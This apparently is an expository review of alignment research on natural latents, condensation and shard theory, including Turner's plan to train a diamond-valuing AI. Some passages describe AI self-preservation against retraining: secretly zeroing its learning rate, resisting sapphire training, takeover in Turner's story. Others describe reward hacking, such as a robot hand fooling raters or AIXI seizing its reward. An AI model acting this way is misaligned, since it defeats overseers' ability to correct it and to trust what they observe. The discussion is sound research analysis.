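Suppose Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ is natural. In her model, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always agree, and since Bob makes the same predictions, they always agree in his model as well. Bob's model therefore contains a redundant latent, whether or not he has ever thought about it. His own latent $\Lambda^B$ is a mediator, so it determines this redundant latent, and there is a function $g$ such that

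$$\Lambda^A = g(\Lambda^B).$$

Alice can know this without knowing anything about the concepts Bob uses.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Suppose Alice wants it to cover every latent that Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, which is a mediator because someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing from seeing it again, so Alice's latent has to be a function of $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so her latent has to be a function of $X_2$ as well, which is the definition of redundancy. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, their latents are the same up to relabelling.

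In the three-bit world, Bob might keep track of $A$ and of whether $A$ matches $S$. Neither of these is $S$, but together they determine it. If Alice's concept were instead the pair $(S, A)$, Bob's variables would not be guaranteed to determine it, because he might use $(S, B)$, which doesn't determine $A$.

De Blanc's search could end in several different maps, but the assumptions behind a natural latent determine a single map, $g$. If Alice has a utility function $U$ over the values of her latent, $U \circ g$ translates it into Bob's terms.

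### Concepts that only nearly qualify

Exact natural latents are rare because they require a fact that can be computed from either observation alone, so that $f_1(X_1)$ always equals $f_2(X_2)$, and that also explains all of the dependence between the two observations.

A little noise is enough to rule this out. Let $X_1$ be a fair bit and let $X_2$ be a copy of it that noise flips 10% of the time. All four combinations of values can occur, so $f_1(0)$ has to equal both $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$, and so does $f_1(1)$. Only a constant satisfies this. A constant carries no information, so its mediation error is the full mutual information between the two bits, $1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The agent could instead use $X_1$ as the latent. That mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only $X_2$ still lacks $h(0.1) \approx 0.47$ bits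 of it. Each option has an error of about half a bit, which is large because the two observations can share at most one bit.

Larger batches of observations help because the noise averages out. In Wentworth and Lorell's main numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. The median is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same median as the first. Someone who has seen only the second batch still has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

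The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. The median can be calculated exactly from the first batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual error is about 0.04 bits. The example also shows that the two latents need not be equally detailed, since the median gives little information about the bias beyond which side of one half it lies on.

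How good a natural latent a variable is also depends on how the observations are grouped. A single roll of a loaded die gives very little information about how the die is loaded, so the loading is a poor natural latent over 1,000 separate rolls. It is a good one when the same rolls are grouped into two batches of 500.

### What critics found missing in 2023

Wentworth developed this theory over several years, and some of its earlier forms did not hold up. In 2023, three researchers published a long review of the research up to that point. The best-known result of that research was the "telephone theorem", about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message whispered down a line. Information about the first variable can only shrink along the chain. The amount eventually levels off, and the information that remains passes from one variable to the next almost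 unchanged.

The reviewers wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem but doubted that it showed as much as Wentworth thought. The theorem describes what information survives at infinite distance, while useful concepts apply at finite distances. How fast a gear is turning matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased that information by the time it reaches another galaxy. The reviewers also disputed Wentworth's claim that the core theory was about 80% finished, and they worried that he had run no major experiments, even though he had originally developed the mathematics to test the hypothesis. Wentworth accepted the point about finite distances and said the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem addresses the finite-distance objection because it covers finite systems and states its errors explicitly.

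Two of the reviewers' other objections also apply to the newer theorem. The first is that shared information depends on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. Their positions share information, but that shared information can disappear if a physicist describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth answered that physics favours some descriptions, because things interact locally, and that no sensible agent would use variables that mix up distant patches of space. One reviewer replied that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it mixes them. The 2025 theorem does not settle this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide up the observations.

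The second objection is that information theory ignores how hard things are to compute. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function gives a different result for every message, the result contains all the information in the message, but it is practically impossible to recover the message from it. Wentworth agreed completely and said that this had become his main topic of work. The translation theorem proves that $g$ exists, but it sets no limit on how hard $g$ is to compute. The human concept of a tree could therefore follow logically from an AI's model without the AI or anyone else being able to extract it.

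### How fifty bits of disagreement can break the guarantee

The translation theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions are not enough.

The example uses a communication channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. If the channel works, the output equals the input. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. Alice assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

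Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 50 bits, which is very little for a system of two million bits. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit input, because in her model the output almost surely repeats it. Bob's natural latent is empty, because in his model the input and output almost surely share nothing. Both latents meet the naturality conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

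This matters for ontology shifts because 50 bits is very little to learn. If Bob compares the first 50 bits of the output with the input and they all match, he should go from near certainty that the channel is broken to even odds. Ten more matches would make him about 99.9% sure that it works. A learning agent could therefore switch from one natural latent to a completely different one after seeing only about 60 bits of data.

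Some readers thought this was how a good theory should behave. One pointed out that a single experiment can decide between two theories of the brain and change which concepts neuroscientists use. The same reader suggested that a sensible agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each and weigh them against each other, instead of deriving one set from the mixture. That seems right as a description of good reasoning, but an agent whose goal refers to a concept in one hypothesis still has a problem when the evidence favours the other.

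The post also describes a partial repair, in which each agent builds its latent by drawing a fresh value for every variable given the values of all the others. In the channel example, Alice and Bob would still disagree about which latent values to expect, but they would agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the channel. The general version of this bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

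### A failed proof and its replacement

When an agent builds a latent by drawing fresh values, the latent contains some randomness, so the observations don't fully determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents *stochastic*, and call latents that meet the redundancy condition defined above *deterministic*. The condition for a stochastic latent is weaker. Once the agent has seen one observation, the other must give no further information about the latent.

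A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates the difference. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples over the same range of temperatures. Temperature explains why the two go together, and someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. But neither observation reveals the exact temperature. The deterministic counterpart is the coarser fact of whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up.

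The translation theorem covers only deterministic latents, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own in August. The forum version of *Natural Latents*, from September, says this result had let them write the paper for deterministic latents without losing generality, but an update adds that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found a fatal flaw in the proof. At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that the underlying problem was fatal to a large part of their theory, although numerical searches then kept failing to find a counterexample to the result they wanted. The translation theorem didn't depend on the failed proof, but they could no longer be sure that it applied as widely as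 they had thought.

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof. It covers any two observations with finitely many possible values, and any latent $\Lambda$, stochastic or not. It shows that some function $\Gamma$ of the observations satisfies

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \le C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2)\,\big],$$

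with the same constant $C$ in every case. The left side is the total error of $\Gamma$ as a deterministic natural latent, and the right side is $C$ times the total error of $\Lambda$ as a stochastic one.

Lorell's proof gave $C = 1771$. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, this guarantees that a deterministic one exists with an error of at most 1.77 bits, a bound too weak to be useful when the observations share a single bit. Others soon lowered the constant to 96, which reduces the bound to about 0.1 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2, and one commenter reported a proof that it is at least 1.948.

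The result bounds only the sum of the errors. A stronger version, in which $\Gamma$ must also mediate at least as well as $\Lambda$, is false, as the noisy pair of bits shows. A latent that reveals $X_1$ with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank mediates very slightly better than a constant, and its redundancy error is only about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well can't be constant, and every non-constant deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much. Lowering the probability of revealing $X_1$ can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

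Lorell produced the proof with the help of language models and wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Another researcher, who had separately written the conjecture in Lean by hand, confirmed that the proof also established his version. These checks are good reason to trust the result, but people have learned little from the proof so far, since Lorell had not closely studied how it worked and considered it unfit to write out in prose. The result also doesn't show that a good stochastic latent exists in any particular system, and it leaves the problem with the communication channel unsolved.

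### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) has the same aim as natural latents but lets a model have many concepts that apply to different parts of the data. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces the theory through Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with encoding information when all of it must be encoded. In condensation, the model also records which latents contribute to which observations. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) compares this record to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a particular purpose.

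*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains how the theory scores a model. For any group of observations, the score adds up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting only what each latent adds to those above it. This total can't be smaller than the entropy of the observations, and the closer it comes, the better the score. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every group.

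In the three-bit world, the perfect condensation has $S$ contributing to both observations, $A$ only to $X_1$, and $B$ only to $X_2$. Describing $X_1$ takes two bits, $S$ and $A$, which equals the entropy of $X_1$. Describing $X_2$ also takes two bits, and describing both observations takes three, which are again the minimums. A model that packed all three bits into one latent would need three bits to describe $X_1$ alone. A model that generated $X_1$ first and then derived $X_2$ from it would need three bits to describe $X_2$ alone.

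Gillen and Chiang's example has 36 points in a plane that form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the whole set efficiently, but it needs all the earlier points to describe just the last one. A model with separate latents for the centres of the groups, the centres of the clusters and the common shape scores well on most subsets, because a single point gives a fairly good idea of where its cluster is.

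If two models of the same data are both perfect condensations, then each latent in one, together with all the latents above it, corresponds exactly to the matching group of latents in the other. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this, in which a single latent contributes to all the observations. Condensation therefore covers models with levels, such as trees with branches that have leaves, where a single shared latent would be too crude. The guarantee is weaker for imperfect condensations, because some of the information in one concept can end up in neighbouring concepts.

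Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a version for cases where determining a latent takes several observations. One of his examples has many loaded dice, and each observation is the sum from rolling two of them. No single sum reveals how a die is loaded, but enough sums involving that die do. He calls this example somewhat artificial and would like more realistic ones.

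More realistic cases are difficult because concepts at neighbouring scales overlap. An observer who hasn't looked at one of a tree's large branches may not know the overall shape of the tree, so it is unclear which facts belong to "tree" and which to "branch". A random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right at each moment, is harder still. One good model might describe the walk by the point's position at certain times, and another by its position at other times. Each variable in the first model then corresponds roughly to a few variables in the second. An agent whose goal referred to one of these variables would have to decide how to spread the goal over several new ones if it switched models.

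### Whether a more capable AI still makes the same predictions

To apply the translation theorem to an AI that becomes more capable, let Alice be the AI before the change and Bob the same AI afterwards. The theorem then requires the old and new models to make the same predictions about the chosen observations, but better prediction is a large part of becoming more capable.

Some gains leave the relevant predictions unchanged. General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, yet both make practically the same predictions for falling apples. When the diamond gatherer learns that stones consist of atoms, it should still expect the same stones to scratch glass. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist could use the theorem by building concepts on observations that current theory already predicts correctly, so that the concepts are likely to carry over into later theories. The agreement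 is therefore most secure where the old model was already accurate and least secure in unfamiliar situations, which are mainly what the worry about trained values concerns.

The diamond gatherer shows how the agreement can fail. Suppose that in its old model half of all stones sparkle, and exactly those stones conduct heat well. The natural latent behind the two properties is then one bit, which its developers would call "diamond". Later the robot learns that 10% of sparkling stones are cubic zirconia, which conducts heat poorly. Its predictions have changed, the two properties no longer match perfectly, and the only exact natural latent left is a constant.

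Two approximate natural latents remain, both with zero mediation error. "Conducts heat" excludes zirconia and has a redundancy error of 0.23 bits, while "sparkles" includes zirconia and has an error of 0.24 bits. The developers wanted "conducts heat", but its error is lower only because of how common the different stones happen to be. If 60% of stones sparkled instead of half, "sparkles" would have the lower error. Like de Blanc's criterion, naturality does not depend on which concept the developers meant.

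The errors are also averages over the situations the agent expects. If only one sparkling stone in a billion were zirconia, the two concepts would be nearly identical by every measure in the theory, and a translation that confused them would count as almost perfect. But a powerful agent can change which situations are common. A robot that built a zirconia factory, for example, could make most sparkling stones zirconia. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives a related example. "Red and short" is a natural way to recognize tulips in a garden where all the tulips are red, but if someone painted every tulip blue, the concept would have to change with the data.

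### Recovering a concept and keeping a goal attached to it

Even when the agreement holds, the theorem's guarantee is limited. The raw observation $X_1$ is a mediator, so the theorem applies even to an agent that stores its data and has no concepts. It also applies to Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule simulation of people, but there it shows only that the concept is somewhere in the simulation, which he already considered the easy part.

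Wentworth and Lorell do give reasons to expect more than this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel benefits from representing it. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so a system that has to work when some of its inputs are missing benefits from keeping track of it. These arguments about what training tends to favour are reasonable, but they are informal and not part of the proof.

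Goals don't appear in the theorem either. It establishes that a function $g$ turns the new model's variables into the old concept, so $U \circ g$ would be the correct translation of a goal $U$ that referred to that concept. Someone still has to find $g$ and connect the goal to its output, or the agent has to learn to do so itself.

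## The shard theory reply: many contextual values formed by reinforcement

A concept that survives an ontology shift doesn't help developers if the agent stops caring about it. Shard theorists try to explain how a learning agent comes to care about a concept, and why it might keep caring as its understanding of the world changes. Their starting example is people, who acquire values while they learn about the world and usually keep many of them as they learn more.

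Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), were the main originators of shard theory. In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that the genome supplies some crude reward circuitry and that each person's values grow out of what that circuitry reinforces. They reject the idea that human values are a large set of detailed drives written into the genome.

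### How a taste of juice becomes a value

Shard theory's main example is a baby who drinks juice. The sugar sets off the baby's innate reward circuitry. The brain then performs *credit assignment*, picking out the recent thoughts and movements that led to the reward and making them more likely in similar situations. If the baby had just grabbed a pouch and put it to its mouth, it becomes more likely to do so the next time it sees one.

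So far the baby has only a habit, triggered only when it sees a pouch. But sometimes the baby turns around, sees a pouch and drinks from it, and the turning gets some of the credit. The baby is also learning to predict its surroundings, and it begins to keep track of things it can't see. One day it thinks of the pouch in the next room, crawls there and drinks. Credit assignment now strengthens the thought about where the juice was and the plan built on that thought. After this has happened many times, the baby tends to favour any plan it expects to end in juice, including plans it has never tried.

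Pope and Turner call this kind of influence a *shard*. LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, a reference page last edited in January 2026, defines shards as computations in a biological or artificial network that steer behaviour and become active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example from adult life. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This forms a friendship shard.

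Pope and Turner describe shards that are active at the same time as bidding against each other. The juice shard makes plans that contain juice more likely to win, other shards push for other plans, and the baby acts on the result. Neuroscientists already describe simpler brains this way. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions each promote one action, such as mating or fleeing, and the striatum gives the strongest bidder control of the muscles. Some critics complain that most of what is true in shard theory was already in the scientific literature under other names, but that overlap, if anything, makes the basic picture more believable.

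### What the theory assumes about the brain

Pope and Turner make three assumptions. The first is that most of the brain's circuits, especially those in the cortex, start out roughly random and learn nearly everything from experience. Pope qualified this in a 2023 interview on AXRP. He said that the genome gives the cortex some structure at birth, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour, much like the starting weights of an artificial network.

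The second assumption is that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, as a language model learns by predicting text. The third is that it also does reinforcement learning, with rewards from innate circuitry. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) therefore models the neocortex as a trained network and the older structures beneath it as the source of its rewards. On this model, a person's values depend on what the reward circuitry responds to and on what happens to the person.

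Turner supports the first assumption with an argument about death. People fear death, but "death" is a learned concept, and the neurons that represent it are in different places in different brains, so the genome can't contain an instruction to connect them to fear. The difficulty that Wentworth calls pointing applied to evolution too, yet people still come to care about friends, justice and other things they had to learn about. Pope and Turner conclude that a fairly simple learning process can attach values to learned concepts, and they want to know how it does so.

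### Reward as a cause of values

Many researchers used to assume that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would want reward. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argued that this confuses the cause of a value with its object. A common family of algorithms, called policy gradient methods, changes a network's weights $\theta$ according to a rule that in its simplest form is

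$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ scales the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. $R$ only determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The rule strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and those computations need not represent reward.

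Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. Beforehand, the person may have been thinking that seeing their friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was close. The reward strengthens those thoughts, so the person comes to value friends and pizza. If they had instead been thinking about how strongly pizza would activate their reward circuitry, they would become a little more interested in reward itself. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He expected few trained agents to become reward optimizers.

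He applied the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot later understands that pressing the button for itself would make it more likely to do so again, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Its existing values favour a tidy room, and a robot that kept pressing the button would leave the rubbish on the floor.

Two arguments against this view have some force. The first is that textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner answered that the guarantees require the agent to try every action, and that by the same logic, a person's brain would force them to cross the world for cocaine. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second argument is that training selects for agents that get high reward. This is true, but if the agent gets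 reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for agents that seek the goal and for agents that seek red objects.

The argument also depends on the algorithm. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximize reward, would seize control of its reward signal. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Another critic argued that language models fall within that range regardless of how developers train them, because they have learned to imitate people who plan.

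Turner's conclusion is only partly reassuring, even where he is right. If reward does not become the agent's goal, developers can't choose the goal by choosing the reward, as the diamond gatherer showed. They would have to influence which computations are running when the agent receives the reward.

### Why the values might last

Shard theorists expect an agent to protect its values, but only once it understands them well enough to predict how they would change. A sharded agent evaluates plans using its current values, much as the agent in earlier work judges the future by its current utility function. The difference is that a sharded agent has many values, and each can give it a reason to resist losing that value. If it predicts that a plan would make it care less about diamonds, and so lead to fewer diamonds, its diamond shard counts against the plan. This protection works equally well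 for values the developers never wanted.

They also doubt that a learning agent has a single ontology that it later replaces with another. A child knows her mother by sight, voice and smell, as the person others call by a certain name, and as someone who comes home at six. Each is a partial model of the same person, and the child's love forms while she is using all of them. When she later learns physics, she gains one more way to describe her mother, and her love has already carried over between several. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, had a utility function defined on one model, so whether its values survived depended on a single translation from that model to the new one.

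People learn at school that their friends are made of atoms, and they go on caring about their friends. Pope and Turner take such cases as evidence that ordinary learning can preserve a value through a change of ontology, without any special mechanism for translating it.

However, learning that a friend is made of atoms is an easy case, because atomic theory leaves almost every everyday prediction about the friend unchanged. That is the condition under which Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation. People do much worse when a new description separates things that had always gone together. For example, medicine can now keep a body alive after the brain has died, and families and doctors disagree about whether the patient is still there. People also keep receiving rewards after they learn about atoms. The friend still smiles, and the smile still triggers the same circuitry.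 An AI whose training has ended gets no such reinforcement. The evidence from people therefore shows that values can survive a change of ontology while the original reinforcement continues, but it is less informative about an AI that developers train once and then deploy.

One reader of the theory described how the process might fail in an AI that values warmth. The AI learns that there are only moving particles and drops the value because it can't find anything called warmth in the new theory. The reader guessed that a sufficiently reflective AI would see how the old and new concepts correspond, but thought it might lose some values first.

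Another worry is that a powerful agent will find plans that fool its own values. If a network recognizes diamonds imperfectly, some strange object or image will activate its diamond concept more strongly than any diamond does, and an agent looking for the highest score might choose to make that instead. Turner replies that an agent with a diamond shard isn't looking for the highest score. He imagines a plan to trick himself into believing that he was spending time with friends. He predicts that the plan would end in daydreaming, and he rejects it because he wants to see his friends. Pope's account of how people generate plans supports this. Someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out, and it doesn't occur to them that an explosion would also remove her.

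So a value has to correctly score only the plans that the agent considers, not every conceivable plan. Turner concedes that agents may fool themselves a little by accident, because an agent that compares many plans tends to choose one it has overrated. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent then overrates the plan with the best estimate by about 1.5 on average if it compares 10 plans, 3.2 if it compares 1,000, and 4.9 if it compares a million. The error grows slowly, which supports Turner's view that the effect is mild. It can grow much faster if there are a few plans that the agent would drastically overrate, since a longer search is more likely to find one of them.

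### Turner's plan for an AI that values diamonds

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) turns these ideas into a plan for training an AI that makes a great many diamonds and still wants to after it becomes much smarter than people. Diamonds stand in for human values, so Turner would count the plan as a success even if the AI killed everyone. The AI can have other values too, and Turner thinks it would be far harder to produce one that cared only about diamonds. He warns that he made up many of the details.

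In the first stage of training, a large network learns to predict text, images and other data, and then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of this stage, the network should have a concept of diamond. One reason Turner expects this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, so his plan partly depends on the other reply.

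The trainers then reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Since the network already represents diamonds, Turner thinks one of the easiest changes for the algorithm to make is to add something like "if there is a diamond, go towards it". But "if there is something shiny, go towards it" would earn the same reward, so the trainers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, and penalize the robot for approaching the replacement.

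A small calculation shows what these swaps do. Let $d$ be 1 if the object is a diamond and 0 if not, and let $s$ be 1 if it is shiny. Suppose the robot approaches with probability $p = \sigma(w_d d + w_s s)$, where $\sigma$ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. Both weights start at zero, so $p = 1/2$. After an approach that earns reward $R$, the policy gradient rule gives

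$$\Delta w_d = \alpha R (1-p)\, d, \qquad \Delta w_s = \alpha R (1-p)\, s.$$

One rewarded approach to a diamond raises both weights by $\alpha/2$, so the robot also becomes more attracted to shiny things in general. If the same batch of training data includes an approach to a shiny stone that isn't a diamond, with a reward of $-1$, then $w_s$ falls by $\alpha/2$ and the two changes to it cancel, so only $w_d$ grows. This works because the network already distinguishes diamonds from other shiny things. If cubic zirconia also activated its diamond concept, the negative reward would lower $w_d$ too, and training would not separate the two weights.

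Turner wants the trainers to do this early, before the robot understands that it is in training. A robot that did understand might avoid the sapphire to stop training from removing its liking for shiny things. He thinks occasional mistakes by the trainers would do little harm, because they would only weakly reinforce some other habit. He also thinks the plan avoids disputes about how pure a diamond must be. The more strongly an object activates the robot's diamond concept, the more strongly the robot approaches it, so the robot should prefer typical diamonds to doubtful ones.

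The tasks then become harder. The robot walks to a diamond, wins simulated chess games and solves mazes in the real world, always with a diamond at the end. Each task may create its own shard, such as one for solving mazes, but only the diamond shard contributes to all of them, so it grows the most. The trainers also offer gambles, giving the robot a negative reward for choosing two certain diamonds and a positive one for choosing a 50% chance of five. This trains it to care about the expected number of diamonds.

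During this stage, the network keeps learning about the world and may acquire stranger and more accurate concepts. Turner argues that the diamond concept has "job security" because decisions based on it already earn the reward. Because of the factor $1-p$ in the calculation, when the robot approaches diamonds 99% of the time, each further reward changes the weights only one-fiftieth as much as the first did, so there is little pressure to build a replacement. This protects the concept only in situations where it already works. In a new kind of task where some other concept earned more reward, the updates would be large again.

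Finally, the AI begins to model itself. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. They have to know this about themselves to predict whether they will leave the house without eating any. An AI that predicts its own behaviour would similarly learn which situations activate which of its values, and how training changes them. It could then test each update on an isolated copy of itself, revert to an earlier version if it noticed its values drifting, or secretly set its learning rate to zero. In Turner's story, it eventually takes over the world and settles the remaining conflicts between its shards in a values handshake.

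An AI that had learned to love shiny things could use the same methods to keep that value, and developers who discovered the mistake would find it very hard to correct. The outcome therefore depends on the early stages, which Turner considers an advantage because researchers can study them in weak systems. He leaves several questions open, including how to make sure that the diamond shard forms and that other shards don't remove it later. Another concerns ontology shift. If an AI that thinks it is a robot discovers that it is a program spread across a server farm, it is unclear what being "near" a diamond would then mean. Soares published a critique within days. In a reply to *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), a defender of the plan agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this a primary way the plan could go wrong.

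### The evidence that values are heritable

In October 2022, an evolutionary psychologist objected to the theory's claims about people, arguing that decades of research on heredity contradict its assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Political values and the main personality traits are each about 40% heritable. The psychologist also pointed to genetic influences on the wiring of the whole neocortex.

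The critic argued that if genes supplied only a few crude rewards at birth and people learned the rest from experience, heritability should fall as people grow up. But for some traits it rises. The heritability of intelligence goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and researchers have also found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of two and seven.

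The critic also rejected the argument about death. Genes that happened to build a slightly more useful brain spread, just as genes that built a better eye did, so evolution never needed to locate a concept in a finished brain.

Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without being hard-coded. Political attitudes, for example, are heritable although no gene contains the concept of a political party. Mathematical ability is also heritable, yet our ancestors did no algebra, so the genome is unlikely to contain circuits for it. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect, and Turner expects something similar for values.

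This reply is sound, though limited. Heritability measures differences between people and is weak evidence of how any one person came to have a value. Suppose children differ genetically in how rewarding they find company, and also differ in how pleasant their companions are. If these two sources of variation are equally large and independent, the heritability of sociability will be 50%, even though every child learned from experience who their friends were. Heritability that rises with age can also be consistent with this account, since older children are freer to seek out experiences they find rewarding.

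A harder finding for shard theorists to explain is that growing up in the same family usually has little effect on how similar people turn out. Parents control many of a child's rewards, so if values depended heavily on the details of reinforcement, sharing parents should make children more alike. Shard theorists can reply that about half of the variation is not genetic, and that siblings have different friends, teachers and accidents. But nobody planned those experiences. Turner's plan for diamonds depends on deliberate reinforcement, which the finding suggests has limited control over a person's values, at least within the range of ordinary families.

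### Innate drives and other kinds of learning

Byrnes agrees with much of shard theory, including the claim that the cortex learns its contents from scratch under the influence of innate rewards. But he thinks evolution built a large and specific set of circuits to produce those rewards, with separate drives for hunger, pain, curiosity and social life. In his view, a person's kindness depends on social drives that an AI will lack unless someone works out how to build them.

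A 2024 review of the theory by writers with a background in psychology and neuroscience supports him on one point. A dog raised with the same experiences as a child would still have a dog's values. Since both learn by reinforcement, the difference must come from what they find rewarding or from how their brains are built.

The reviewers agreed with Pope and Turner that learning from rewards depends on context, but thought the theory neglects other kinds of learning. People imitate others from infancy, and the reviewers thought most of the concepts behind long-term plans come from what people have seen or heard from others. People can also direct their attention deliberately, as when someone on a diet reaches for juice out of habit, notices, and pours water instead. And a person can learn to want something without a conscious concept of it, so a conditioned desire doesn't always become a value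 that shapes plans. Conditioned desires can still override deliberate plans, and often do, as in addiction.

These criticisms show that the story of the baby and the juice is incomplete, but they don't show that it is wrong. They matter for transfer because an isolated habit isn't connected to the agent's picture of the world, so it can't lead the agent to look for the same object once the agent describes that object differently. Only values that already influence planning would do that, and the review suggests that reinforcement is just one of the ways people acquire such values.

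### An AI without human reward circuitry

Pope wants developers to copy the process that forms human values instead of trying to specify the result. In the AXRP interview, he compared this to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. A photograph captures the colours more accurately, but a hand copy also reproduces the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Human values may likewise have important features that no one has noticed, such as the boredom in Yudkowsky's example. Filan, the interviewer, objected that a camera gives much finer control over the features one can measure. Pope answered that AI has no equivalent of the camera, because only deep learning works well enough. He also doubts that any method could give an AI an arbitrary goal, as Wentworth hopes to do by retargeting an AI's planning process.

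Pope's case relies on the similarity between brains and artificial networks, which both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning on top. But copying the brain's learning process includes copying its rewards, and Pope and Byrnes disagree about which rewards are needed to produce kindness. Developers could probably supply a few crude rewards if those are enough. If kindness instead takes many specific drives, developers would have to discover what those drives are and how they work, and today's reward models are nothing like them.

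People also learn to cooperate among others of roughly equal power who can tell when they cheat. One commenter doubted that values formed under those conditions would suit a much more powerful agent. The shard theorists replied that reinforcement inside the brain is what changes a person, and that developers can decide exactly what to reinforce in an AI. The commenter answered that human raters can only reward what they see. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand earned approval by moving between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball.

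A shard theorist responded that learning from rewards is the only process known to have produced human values, so anyone who thinks it will fail in AI has to explain why it works in people. One possible explanation is that a person's reward circuitry is inside the brain and responds to tastes, pain and other signals that are hard to fake, whereas a rater sees only the final image. This difference affects which values an AI acquires more than whether it keeps them. Even if kindness required human-like rewards, an AI trained on other rewards might hold on to its values just as firmly.

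### Turner's reassessment after language models

In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner discussed the language models of 2025 and withdrew one of his arguments from 2022. He had argued that an AI would learn about reward too late for it to become the main goal, just as children care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He said that he had been more used to thinking about robots trained by reinforcement learning and did not yet understand language models deeply. Language models learn about reward and AI training from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already be thinking about reward when they receive it, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

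This also weakens his diamond plan, although the essay doesn't discuss this. He planned to swap the objects before the AI knew about its training. A network already trained on a large amount of text might know enough from the start to avoid the sapphire for strategic reasons.

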